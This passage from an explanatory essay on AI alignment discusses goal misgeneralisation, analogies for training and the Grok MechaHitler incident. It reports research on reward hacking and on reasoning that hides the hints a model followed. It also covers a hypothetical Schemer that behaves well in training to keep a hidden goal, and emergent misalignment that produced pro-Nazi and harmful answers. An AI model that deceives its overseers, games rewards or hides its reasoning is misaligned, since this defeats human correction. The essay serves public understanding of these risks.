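This order makes it clear why a good objective is not enough, but a beginner has to accept the idea of an AI that searches and plans before hearing about any failure. The CoinRun agent may not search or plan at all. Koch and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that a system can learn the wrong goal without it. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a popular explainer, calls this area of alignment "obscure and hard-to-understand".

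*Inner Alignment*, another explainer, begins with a more familiar example, a program that learns to recognise cats from pictures in which every cat is white. Such a program may not do what the programmer wanted. The explainer then says that this is not quite inner alignment and switches to a program that solves mazes. One reader was still confused and asked what the fundamental difference was between the cats and the maze. The question was reasonable, because researchers draw the line in different places. Shah and colleagues, for example, are willing to treat the skin lesion program, which is very like the cat program, as a case of goal misgeneralisation.

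CoinRun avoids most of this because it can be explained without Greek or a theory of planning. jbkjr and Langosco hoped it would draw attention to learned goals, as the boat had drawn attention to badly chosen objectives. Neel Nanda, commenting on their post, liked the "cute videos" but found the folder they were in hard to navigate. He suggested a clip of five or ten seconds from training followed by one from the test, and thought the boat had spread partly because its clip was funny and easy to share. Needing two clips is a handicap. The boat looks ridiculous at first sight, but a character running past a coin looks like a bug to anyone who hasn't first seen it collect coins reliably.

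### Learned proxy goals in language models

Cases as clear as CoinRun are harder to find in language models, because the objective often depends on people's judgements and nobody can be sure those were right. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have been trained mostly on harmless questions and so learned to give informative answers whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. In that case the objective itself was wrong, unlike in CoinRun. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings had been inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues leave the matter open.

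Researchers can remove that doubt by using questions with known answers. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on a multiple-choice set in which the right answer was always option A. Every label was correct, just as every coin in CoinRun was real. The models learned to choose answers by their position, and the change also appeared on material unlike anything in their training. A model that always picks A would get full marks in such training but about 25% on a four-option test with the answers shuffled.

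The paper calls this reward hacking in its title but compares it to CoinRun in its text. "Reward hacking" fits during training, when picking A earns a high score in a way nobody intended. The CoinRun comparison fits once the answers are shuffled, because the same habit then loses points, like running past the coin.

This experiment is the closest language-model counterpart to CoinRun, and it has the same limitation, since the researchers created the ambiguity on purpose. Shah and colleagues say the same of many of their own examples, though they did not design the agent to fail when it followed a bad guide. These examples show that a system can learn a proxy goal, but not how often this happens. To measure that, they propose changing, one at a time, features that stayed constant in training and counting how often a system turns out to have learned the wrong goal.

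Earlier work described in the 2026 paper suggests that asking a chatbot why it chose A is a poor substitute for this kind of investigation. In a 2023 experiment, researchers reordered the worked examples in models' instructions so that the answer was always A. The models then produced arguments for A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. In a 2026 study by Young, researchers added misleading hints to difficult questions for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. In 0.5%, it acknowledged the hint only in its answer. Someone who read only the answers would usually not have known that the hint played a part.

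## Grown, not crafted: analogies for how AI is trained

CoinRun takes a while to explain, so books and essays for the general public usually replace the picture of a programmer typing instructions with another familiar one, such as a gardener growing a plant or a child hiring an adult. A useful test of such an analogy is whether it has counterparts for training, the objective and the learned proxy goal, since often one of the three is missing.

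### Growing a plant

"Grown, not crafted" comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would by default escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. On the book's website, *Grown, Not Crafted* explains that the phrase is meant to correct the idea that AIs are like handcrafted software. Modern AIs are code running on computers, but they violate many assumptions people make about such software.

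AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) compares training an AI to giving a plant water, soil and sunlight, which a gardener can do without knowing much about DNA or photosynthesis. Biologists can link some genes to particular traits but would struggle to predict an individual's behaviour from its DNA, and engineers know even less about how an AI's weights produce its behaviour.

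The plant analogy compares training to growth, but it has no counterpart for the training objective or for a learned proxy goal. A tomato seed becomes a tomato plant whether or not the gardener wanted tomatoes, because the plan is already in its DNA and growing doesn't change it. An AI's weights, by contrast, start out random, and training sets them. The analogy explains why nobody can tell how an AI will behave by reading its weights, but not why an AI might pursue the wrong goal.

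The growing analogy helps settle an argument over whether scientists understand AI. Experts sometimes assure television audiences that scientists obviously understand AI because they built it. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that these experts understand the training code and learn by experiment how to get more capable AIs out of it, but hardly ever look at the weights. When some engineers are told that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI, they think this means nobody understands the growing process, and they are understandably indignant. Gyges makes nearly the same distinction in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, arguing that people understand the mathematics but, in most of the ways that matter, don't understand the finished networks.

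According to the forum essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, AI researchers used to look for a working theory of thought, but most have given that up in favour of training enormous networks on enormous amounts of data.

A working model depends on a great many deliberate choices by the company that trains it, though a listener could conclude from "grown" that nobody is in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares partly guard against this misreading in *“Obvious” Insights Take Time*, where they warn readers who can program that their own attempt at gradient descent (the method of adjusting weights step by step) would probably soon run into an error. Insights that look simple afterwards can take decades to find. The company is in charge of its model in roughly the way that an owner is in charge of a dog whose brain nobody designed.

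Software engineers may also object that ordinary software is "grown" too, but the word means something different there. *Growing Software* quotes Frederick Brooks's classic essay *No Silver Bullet*, in which Brooks admired the complexity of living things, wrote that "The secret is that it is grown, not built", and wanted programmers to do the same. He meant that they should add to a program in small steps as they come to understand the problem better. A person still wrote each piece on purpose, whereas the farmers who bred from their woolliest sheep were influencing a process they barely understood.

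The contrast has blurred a little since AI began writing ordinary code. *Growing Software* mentions Enrichlead, a startup whose founder boasted that an AI tool had written all of its platform's code. Within days of the launch, the platform turned out to be full of beginners' security flaws. The founder couldn't get the tool to fix them and shut the platform down. Although no person wrote the faulty code, a competent programmer could have read and corrected it, so its flaws were much more like bugs than like ChatGPT's goblins.

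### Searching for a mind

Holly Elmore wrote *AI is found, not designed* because many people ask her why anyone would program AI to be dangerous. She answers that engineers craft a process for finding a mind, not the mind itself.

Elmore asks readers to picture every possible combination of weights as a possible mind. Most combinations don't work, but a few are very capable. There are far too many to try them all, so the search follows the slope towards combinations that better fit human writing, music and images. The search stands for training, and the fit to human data stands for its objective. A learned proxy goal would come with whichever mind the search happened to reach.

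This analogy is closer to the mathematics than the plant analogy is, because the space of combinations and the slope are both real parts of the method. It also fits CoinRun easily, because an agent that heads for the coin and one that goes right are two points in the space with the same score.

The word "found" wrongly suggests that engineers looked over many finished minds and picked one. Karpathy's miniature language model has 4,192 weights. Even if each could take only two values, there would be $2^{4192}$ combinations, or about $10^{1262}$. Training passes through only 1,000 settings of the weights, each a small step from the last. The route also depends on people's choices, since a different reward would send training in a different direction. The goblins, for example, appeared because a reward that OpenAI designed pushed training toward them.

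Elmore also thinks Elon Musk wasn't exaggerating much when he compared building AI to summoning demons. The comparison may help readers stop suspecting the programmers of a plot, but only by leading them to attribute the malice to the machine instead.

### Evolution and contraception

Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, considers natural selection basically the same process as gradient descent. The comparison is also the central metaphor of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, according to Astral Codex Ten's review.

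Here natural selection stands for training and reproduction for the objective. The learned proxy goals are things people came to want, such as sex, food and status, because wanting them used to go along with having more surviving children. Contraception lets people have sex without having children, and many do, so it separates a proxy goal from the objective, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. AI Frontiers gives another of the book's examples. Prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but evolution produced a taste for sugar, and their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and contains no energy.

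The evolution analogy doesn't suggest a careless programmer, and unlike the plant analogy, it includes both the objective and the proxy goal. But it leaves out the AI's makers. Natural selection has no intentions for a couple using contraception to violate, whereas an alignment failure requires someone who wanted the AI to behave differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares bring the makers back into the analogy with stories about Mink, a fictional chatbot whose objective is to keep its users chatting. In the simplest story, Mink becomes superintelligent, locks people in cages and forces them to chat and express delight all day. In another, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills everyone. In others, it prefers angry partners, or strange strings of text that trigger its sense of engagement more strongly than conversation does.

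The first story resembles the boat race, since Mink pursues exactly what its makers rewarded. In the others, Mink has learned a proxy, as the CoinRun agent did. Readers may not notice this difference, because Yudkowsky and Soares present the later stories as more complicated versions of the first. People also find it hard to stop thinking of AI as software that someone programmed. Astral Codex Ten's review explains the evolution comparison well but still describes Mink as "programmed to maximize user chat engagement".

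### Whether engineers steer better than evolution did

Critics of the comparison say that developers have far more control than evolution ever had, and a small calculation shows how much more. Suppose that 1% of a population carries a gene that makes people keener to have children, and that carriers leave 1% more descendants than everybody else. In the simplest model, the share of carriers $p_t$ after $t$ generations follows

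$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,(1+s)^t$$

with $p_0=0.01$ and $s=0.01$. The gene reaches half the population after about 460 generations, which is some 11,500 years. The contraceptive pill has existed for two or three generations, so selection has hardly begun to respond to it. OpenAI removed the reward for goblins within months.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection and gradient descent differ a great deal. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they point out that everything natural selection learns has to fit into a genome of about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much as the genome.

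They don't find this reassuring. The genome has so little room that natural selection strongly favours simple solutions, and they think genes for being a real friend are a simpler way to make someone look friendly than a complete guide to faking it. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly talk from a model that isn't friendly, just as, they say, a model can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

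That is a good reason not to trust a chatbot's manners, but it also weakens their own comparison. If the two processes are so different that we can infer little from human friendship about what training will produce, it isn't clear why we could infer much more from human contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against generic biological analogies and recommend narrow ones, used with care. The comparison still supports the narrow point that selecting for results can produce something that pursues other goals, and CoinRun shows this without any biology.

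Others object that evolution is the wrong counterpart to training. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* points out that natural selection shaped the brain's structure and its ways of learning, while gradient descent does the learning itself. On this view, the right counterpart to training is what a person learns in a lifetime, and evolution corresponds more closely to the engineers' choice of network and learning method. This fits Mitchell's idea that an AI would have to get its goals from some kind of upbringing.

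*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) criticises a different use of evolution, and won first prize in a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead and its alignment fails to keep up, by analogy with the way human abilities leapt ahead of other animals'. Pope replies that when a generation of animals dies, everything its members learned is lost, and evolution only shifts the balance of traits slightly. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* summarises Pope as arguing that culture explains the whole human leap, because it let people pass on part of what they had learned. One possible answer is that few historical comparisons would survive if every cause had to carry over exactly. Pope's argument is also mainly about how fast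 abilities grow, so a person could accept all of it and still worry that a trained system may learn the wrong goal.

Some critics deny that evolution failed. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that intelligence did not lead humans to stop reproducing and die out. Measured by reproduction, human intelligence was an enormous success. A commenter discussing another critical post, *The evolution argument sucks*, observed that people have far more babies than chance would produce, though far fewer than they could, and thought it a matter of interpretation whether to call this aligned. The two sides disagree because one counts descendants and the other looks at what people are trying to do. A company in evolution's position would have a product that mostly did its job while pursuing a different goal, which would be tolerable as long as pursuing that goal also got the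 job done.

In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about the comparison, a character called Simplicia makes a more practical objection. She says that developers train systems for very specific tasks all the time, and that this experience flatly contradicts the idea that training for something can't produce it. She is right about most of what AI products do every day, but the CoinRun agent also did its specific task extremely well until researchers moved the coin.

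The analogy between evolution and AI training would be stronger if it predicted anything besides doom. A reply in the forum thread *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* offers some parallels. For example, people who craft inputs to fool a model can usually beat the people defending it, and similar arms races are very common in nature. But this is weak support, because it is easier to find parallels to known results than to predict new ones.

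### Breeding as a closer comparison

The analogy with selective breeding again includes a counterpart for the developer, the breeder. Breeding stands for training, and the trait the breeder selects for stands for the objective. A pointless or harmful trait that comes along with the chosen one stands for the unwanted part of what a model learns. *Growing Software* notes that dog breeders often got unwanted results that plagued whole lines of dogs. People already understand that breeders are responsible for how dogs turn out, even though they don't design them directly.

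*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, compares current training to selective breeding and the methods the company hopes to develop to genetic engineering. Goodfire says developers now train a model, test it, adjust the setup in ways they hope will work and train again, but can't steer the process during training. Goodfire has an interest in describing current methods as crude, since it is working on a replacement.

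In a good example from Goodfire, developers train a model on texts in which somebody does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. The model gets better at arithmetic but also learns to talk like a pirate. Unlike evolution, developers can choose the texts, but they can't simply choose which of the two lessons the model learns. Goodfire says that identifying and blocking the part of each weight change that goes with pirate talk doesn't work, because training then teaches the model pirate talk in another way. It says other methods can separate the lessons, but so far mostly for relatively simple behaviours.

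### A child who has to hire an adult

Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) asks the reader to imagine being an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to help. The child has to hire a grown-up to run the company, manage the money and make the decisions a parent would, and can judge applicants only by an interview or work trial, without CVs or references. Some applicants are Saints, who really want to help. Others are Sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions, and others are Schemers, who want the company for their own purposes.

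No test the child can think of tells the applicants apart. If the child asks for their plans, the best-sounding one may be terrible. If the child picks the applicant whose decisions are most like an eight-year-old's, the company will probably fail. The child could put each applicant in charge for a while, but a Sycophant will aim to please and a Schemer will behave well until the job is secure.

Cotra explains that hiring stands for training, and the child stands for a person trying to train a powerful model while seeing only its outward behaviour. The tests stand for the objective. A Sycophant pursues high marks on the tests, so it corresponds to a model with a wrong objective, such as an AI financial adviser that puts customers into Ponzi schemes because it earns approval for high returns. A Schemer corresponds to a model that has learned a proxy goal and hides it.

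Cotra describes how that might happen in a model that designs drugs. Early in training, a better understanding of physics and chemistry nearly always leads to better drugs, so the model comes to pursue understanding for its own sake. Later it learns enough about the world to realise it is in training. It then designs drugs as helpfully as it can, so that training won't change its goal before it can build particle colliders. The first step is much the same as in CoinRun, but the other two require a model that understands its situation and plans around it.

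The analogy answers the question that Elmore keeps hearing. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, includes the essay among its readings, and the audio edition opens with that question and the reply "Because we might not know how to do otherwise." The analogy also avoids making the developers look careless, since few people would blame an eight-year-old for being fooled by a clever adult. If anything, it is too lenient on the developers, because the child inherited the company and had to hire someone, while AI companies choose to build their systems and decide when to release them.

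Another weakness is that the applicants arrive with their motives already formed, whereas training forms whatever motives a model has. Cotra says the analogy isn't perfect, and reports that optimists find it too anthropomorphic. They expect advanced models to behave more like tools, or to act from habit. Pessimists reply that pursuing long-term goals is a simple and natural way to do well at many complex tasks, so training will strongly favour it. The CoinRun agent supports the optimists to some extent, because it moved to the right out of habit and was not a Saint, a flatterer or a schemer.

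People can use the story to argue about remedies. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* suggests that the child could limit what the new employee knows or is allowed to do, or have the applicants criticise one another so that the child only has to check simple facts. The pessimists Cotra describes doubt the second idea because they expect most applicants to be Schemers, who would do better by working together.

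### Logic and intuition

Nicky Case's *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans*, an illustrated guide for beginners, divides the problems into those of AI "logic" and those of AI "intuition". Under logic, Case explains Bostrom's instrumental convergence in simpler words. Deep learning gives AI intuition, but this intuition can pick up human prejudices, people can't inspect it, and it may fail in new situations. Case adds that a partial failure could be worse than a complete one, since an AI with "intact skills, but broken goals" would skilfully pursue the wrong thing.

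In the intuition analogy, learning from examples stands for training, as when people learn to recognise faces without being able to say how. The broken goals stand for the learned proxy, but nothing clearly stands for the objective. "Broken" is also slightly misleading, because it suggests that a sound goal was later damaged. The CoinRun agent had the same goal all along, and only the levels changed.

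A reader commenting on the guide's LessWrong copy found the division too neat, while acknowledging that Case admits to oversimplifying. Case dates the shift from logic to intuition to around 2000, but the reader would choose 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The division also obscures systems that use both logic and intuition, such as AlphaGo, which searched through possible moves with the help of trained networks.

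### From "not understood" to "dangerous"

Calling AI "grown" doesn't by itself show that it is dangerous, because a process can be poorly understood and still harmless. People baked with yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was. In *Fearing the Terminator*, published by Mind Matters, software architect Brendan Dixon concentrates on the "grown" argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In his summary, they argue that modern AI is grown, that people lose control over what they grow, and that the resulting minds will develop goals of their own and probably kill everyone.

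Dixon grants that engineers don't know what the individual weights mean. But he says that an AI is "gathered, not grown", because engineers guide a well-defined process that collects correlations from text. He adds that language models work with tokens, which are fragments such as "thera" and "pist". Since these mean nothing by themselves, he concludes that a model can't grasp meaning and has no mind. (Mind Matters promotes the view that humans are exceptional, so it isn't neutral on this.)

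The argument about tokens would also rule out meaningful books, since letters mean nothing by themselves either. The danger also doesn't depend on whether there is a mind. The program that booked Alice's flights had only three numbers and still pursued the wrong goal. "Gathered" fairly describes how a model learns from text, but it fits less well when developers reward a model for its own attempts, and nobody can tell from it what the model will do with what it has gathered.

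Dixon is right, however, that growing something doesn't mean losing control of it, since a gardener can pull up a plant. Yudkowsky and Soares need two further premises: that the goals an AI learns will differ from what people wanted, and that it will become too powerful for people to correct. The evolution comparison is evidence for the first. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer finds the book's case for that premise remarkably good, but wonders whether it is the step most people doubt. He puts the risk of catastrophe below 25%, and guesses that Yudkowsky's institute would say 95 to 99%.

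Much of his disagreement is about the second premise. In the book's main scenario, a new technique suddenly makes one AI far more capable, and it goes from safe to dangerous before anyone notices. He considers the technique an unjustified assumption that happens to produce the result Yudkowsky and Soares expect. He finds it more plausible that AI will improve gradually and that companies will have some time to catch misaligned systems in testing. LeCun and Russell have a similar dispute over whether people will be able to correct a powerful machine. Comparing AI to plants or job applicants can't settle this question.

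### Choosing an analogy

The best analogy depends on what the listener already believes. Someone who suspects a plot needs a different analogy from someone who thinks engineers have no influence.

| Analogy | Misunderstanding it corrects | New misunderstanding it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Growing a plant | Engineers can read an AI's behaviour in its code | Nobody is in charge, or the result was fixed in the seed |
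| Searching for a mind | Somebody must have put the danger there | Engineers inspected many finished minds and had no part in shaping the one they chose |
| Evolution and contraception | A system ends up wanting whatever training selected for | Developers have as little control as natural selection had |
| Selective breeding | Developers either wrote the behaviour or had nothing to do with it | Developers can always breed out a fault once they see it |
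| A child hiring an adult | Good test results prove good intentions | An AI arrives with human motives, and its makers are innocent children |
| Logic and intuition | An AI only follows explicit rules | A system uses one or the other, and its goal was sound until it broke |

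## Grok's MechaHitler posts: mistake, intention or side effect

On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic stereotypes and called itself MechaHitler, after a video game character. xAI also owns the social network X, where Grok replies publicly when people tag it in a post. Journalists and researchers had to explain this alignment failure while it was still in the news.

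### From an improved Grok to an apology

Musk thought Grok's answers were too left-wing. On 21 June he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use for training. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

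On 4 July Musk announced xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over the same weekend the company changed Grok's published system prompt. In the new version, xAI instructed Grok to assume opinions from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. Users accused Grok of leaning to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

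Another change went live at about 11 p.m. California time on Monday 7 July, and nobody at xAI noticed a problem until the next morning. The fullest timeline is in the transcript of *MechaHitler*, a video by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and campaigns about the risks of AI. Polish users got obscene replies about their politicians first, because it was already Tuesday morning in Poland. At about 8 a.m. in California, a troll account named Cindy Steinberg gloated over the deaths of white children. Grok responded to the surname with "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When someone asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. Other users got it to write violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator, and to give advice on breaking into his home. xAI switched off Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m.

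The screenshots that spread showed the worst replies among a great many. If a chatbot gives a vile answer with probability $q$ and people provoke it $n$ times, the chance of at least one vile answer is $1-(1-q)^n$. With $q$ at only 0.1% and 5,000 attempts, the chance is over 99%. People can also hide extra instructions to Grok in a post, as Mowshowitz warned that week in *No, Grok, No*. But the problem went beyond a few unlucky replies. Members of Congress wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope over 100 times in an hour (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025).

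xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation, which is that Monday's update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. They stayed active for 16 hours. Engineers then experimented with the instructions to see which of them mattered, and blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response". The last told it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

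xAI blamed Grok's system prompt and not the underlying language model, The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. According to xAI, lines in the prompt led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its "core values" and to copy the tone of earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

Grok's account told users that xAI had fixed "a bug". The word fits the update, which loaded the wrong text, better than it explains how a few lines about candour and tone led Grok to praise Hitler.

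### Carelessness, intention or a model that went too far

Most people who tried to explain the posts blamed a careless update, an owner who wanted such a chatbot, or a model that went much further than anyone intended when instructed to be less politically correct.

The timing supports the explanation that a careless update caused the posts. The worst ones appeared within hours of the update and stopped when xAI switched off Grok's replies. Mowshowitz also noted reports that the private version of Grok, which people use in a separate tab, did not change, which fits a fault in the public version's instructions. xAI had also had similar accidents before. In February, Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and an xAI engineer blamed an employee. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball,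 and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification".

However, this account comes from xAI, and outsiders can't check it without seeing the results of its experiments. The old instructions can't explain anything Grok wrote before Monday night's update. Mowshowitz's list of early signs of trouble includes replies in which Grok said electing more Democrats would be detrimental and discussed Jewish executives' influence on Hollywood. If any of these replies came before the update, they had another cause.

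The case for intention rests on what Musk had said and done. He had promised to overhaul Grok because it repeated the "legacy media", and he had asked for politically incorrect training material. The February and May changes each favoured views he held or protected his reputation. The writer James Medlock called the July posts a success at alignment, given what Musk himself posted. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a chatbot calling itself MechaHitler served neither Musk's interests nor his intentions, since it alienated powerful people and xAI silenced it at once. Mowshowitz agreed with Yudkowsky, though he thought what Musk did want was probably vile too.

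Yudkowsky is more convincing here, because xAI was about to launch a new model, Grok 4, and had good reason to avoid a scandal that week. But his reply only shows that Musk didn't want this result. Musk could still have pushed Grok in this direction.

A chatbot may repeat its owner's opinions without anyone having told it to. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that Grok 4 often looked up Musk's views before answering questions on sensitive subjects, although its official instructions did not tell it to. xAI called this undesirable and promised to fix the model. In May, the AI researcher Matthew Guzdial had told 404 Media, in *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide*, that it isn't easy to make a language model spread one person's ideology quickly, though a company could try by changing the system prompt.

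The remaining explanation is based on what the instructions left out. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so the model must have drawn that content from its training or from the X posts it was reading. Grok did follow the instructions in a sense, because a reply that reflects the tone of a thread full of neo-Nazis will sound like a neo-Nazi wrote it. The failure was that nothing in the model's training stopped it from matching that tone.

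The instructions may not have been enough to cause the posts without something unusual in Grok's training. Before xAI gave its account, Mowshowitz was very confident that adding the published line about political incorrectness to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar, and he presumed that xAI had also changed Grok's training. Anyone could test the three older lines by giving them to other companies' models in the same threads. If those models stayed polite, Grok's training must have contributed. It is also unclear which model wrote the posts. Czopek attributes them to Grok 3, while 80,000 Hours mentions decent evidence that xAI had quietly switched to a newer model over the weekend.

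### How the news explained it

Four articles for general readers gave different answers: Czopek's, NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, and Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* in The Conversation.

| Article | Main cause | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Czopek, PolitiFact | New instructions, combined with training on X posts | Somebody turned Grok's political incorrectness up too far |
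| NPR | A new instruction to a model that had learned from unfiltered internet text | xAI gave an instruction, and the model responded in a way it couldn't predict |
| Engadget | Probably a change in training, perhaps together with the prompt | Nobody outside xAI knows yet |
| Snoswell, The Conversation | Choices that xAI made at several stages of development | Grok's behaviour reflects its owner's beliefs |

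Czopek quotes an expert who compares the change to turning a dial for political incorrectness. The comparison conveys that one sentence can have a large effect, but it also suggests that xAI could have chosen exactly how much political incorrectness it wanted. NPR avoids that suggestion by quoting Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and says that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and only predict the next word. His point helps counter the idea that a prompt works like code, but it can also mislead, because Grok apparently followed too closely the instruction to match people's tone.

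Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget he doubted that the deleted line about political incorrectness was to blame. He said that relying on one system prompt alone to hold back Nazi rhetoric would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He thought a change in training was more likely, but Engadget concluded that the public didn't have enough information to be sure.

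Snoswell gives the clearest explanation of how a company can shape a chatbot through the data it first learns from, later training on feedback, the system prompt, and filters. He cites a report that xAI told the people rating Grok's answers to look for "woke ideology". He contrasts Grok with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages in 2016. In his view, Tay's racism was an unintended consequence, while Grok's behaviour came "at least partially from its design". Readers can easily miss the word "partially" because he also uses the phrase "systemic ideological programming", which many will take as an accusation that somebody wrote the antisemitism into Grok.

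Czopek, NPR and Snoswell all stress the instructions that xAI had published, but xAI did not name those among the lines responsible. Czopek and NPR wrote before xAI gave its account. xAI evidently didn't think the line about politically incorrect claims was the problem, since it was back in the published prompt for Grok 4 soon afterwards, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*.

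### Emergent misalignment

A few months before the Grok posts, Jan Betley and colleagues at the non-profit Truthful AI found that a small amount of narrow training can turn a polite chatbot into one that praises Nazis. They called this emergent misalignment. They discovered it by accident, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI model, by training it further on 6,000 examples, each containing a request for code and an answer with a security flaw. Nothing in the examples pointed out the flaws.

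The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. When the researchers asked it to rate its own alignment out of 100, it gave itself 40. When they asked it harmless questions unrelated to code, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that a woman tired of her husband bake him muffins with antifreeze. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers.

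In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who led the research, explains two comparisons that helped to identify the cause. The hostile answers did not appear when the researchers trained the model on the same requests with secure code. They also mostly disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code, for instance for a computer security class. So the insecure code alone was not enough to make the model hostile. The training seems to have had that effect because the assistant in the examples gave flawed code to people who hadn't asked for it and might not notice.

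Evans offers a partial explanation. A language model has learned about many kinds of character from the texts it has read, and further training can be seen as narrowing down which character the assistant is. Let $D$ be the insecure code, and compare an assistant who is malicious in general with one who is malicious only when writing Python:

$$\frac{P(\text{general}\mid D)}{P(\text{narrow}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid\text{general})}{P(D\mid\text{narrow})}\times\frac{P(\text{general})}{P(\text{narrow})}$$

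If both characters would write the same bad code, the training examples fit both explanations equally well, as in CoinRun. The first fraction on the right is then 1, so the second determines which character is more likely. For example, if generally malicious characters were 50 times as common in human writing as characters who are malicious only when writing Python (an invented number), the general character would be 50 times as likely.

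Some experiments on models' internals are consistent with this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in misaligned models. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers blocked a similar pattern throughout the extra training, and the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. But Evans says there is no full explanation yet, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as still contested. It also notes that measured rates depend substantially on who or what judges the answers.

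### What this suggests about Grok

Emergent misalignment makes it plausible that xAI could have trained a neo-Nazi chatbot without trying to. A model trained on insecure code praised Nazis, even though the code contained no politics. A company that deliberately trained its chatbot to offend people would run a much greater risk of this. Mowshowitz raised the possibility the week of the posts and guessed that such effects played some part.

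A later experiment suggests how training and a prompt could combine to cause misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on normal recipes mixed with fish recipes that included a poisonous ingredient, which made up 20% of the total. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. If something similar happened to Grok, its training could have left a tendency that appeared only under the old instructions. That would also explain why the private version seemed unaffected.

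But there is no direct evidence that this happened. In the experiments, researchers changed the models' weights, whereas xAI says that on 7 July it changed only the instructions. Grok had learned partly from X posts, which are full of extremist material, so it could have imitated a neo-Nazi without becoming malicious in general. Snoswell says nobody outside xAI knows whether the company used the statements that Musk collected. Even if it did, they came from people, and Wang and colleagues found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent.

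The posts alone aren't enough to show which explanation is right. Betley's model gave malicious answers to harmless questions, while Grok's worst replies mostly came after people baited it. Engadget reported that some of Grok's Nazi references were unprompted, but Grok could read other people's X posts and may have picked up the references there.

### The 80,000 Hours video

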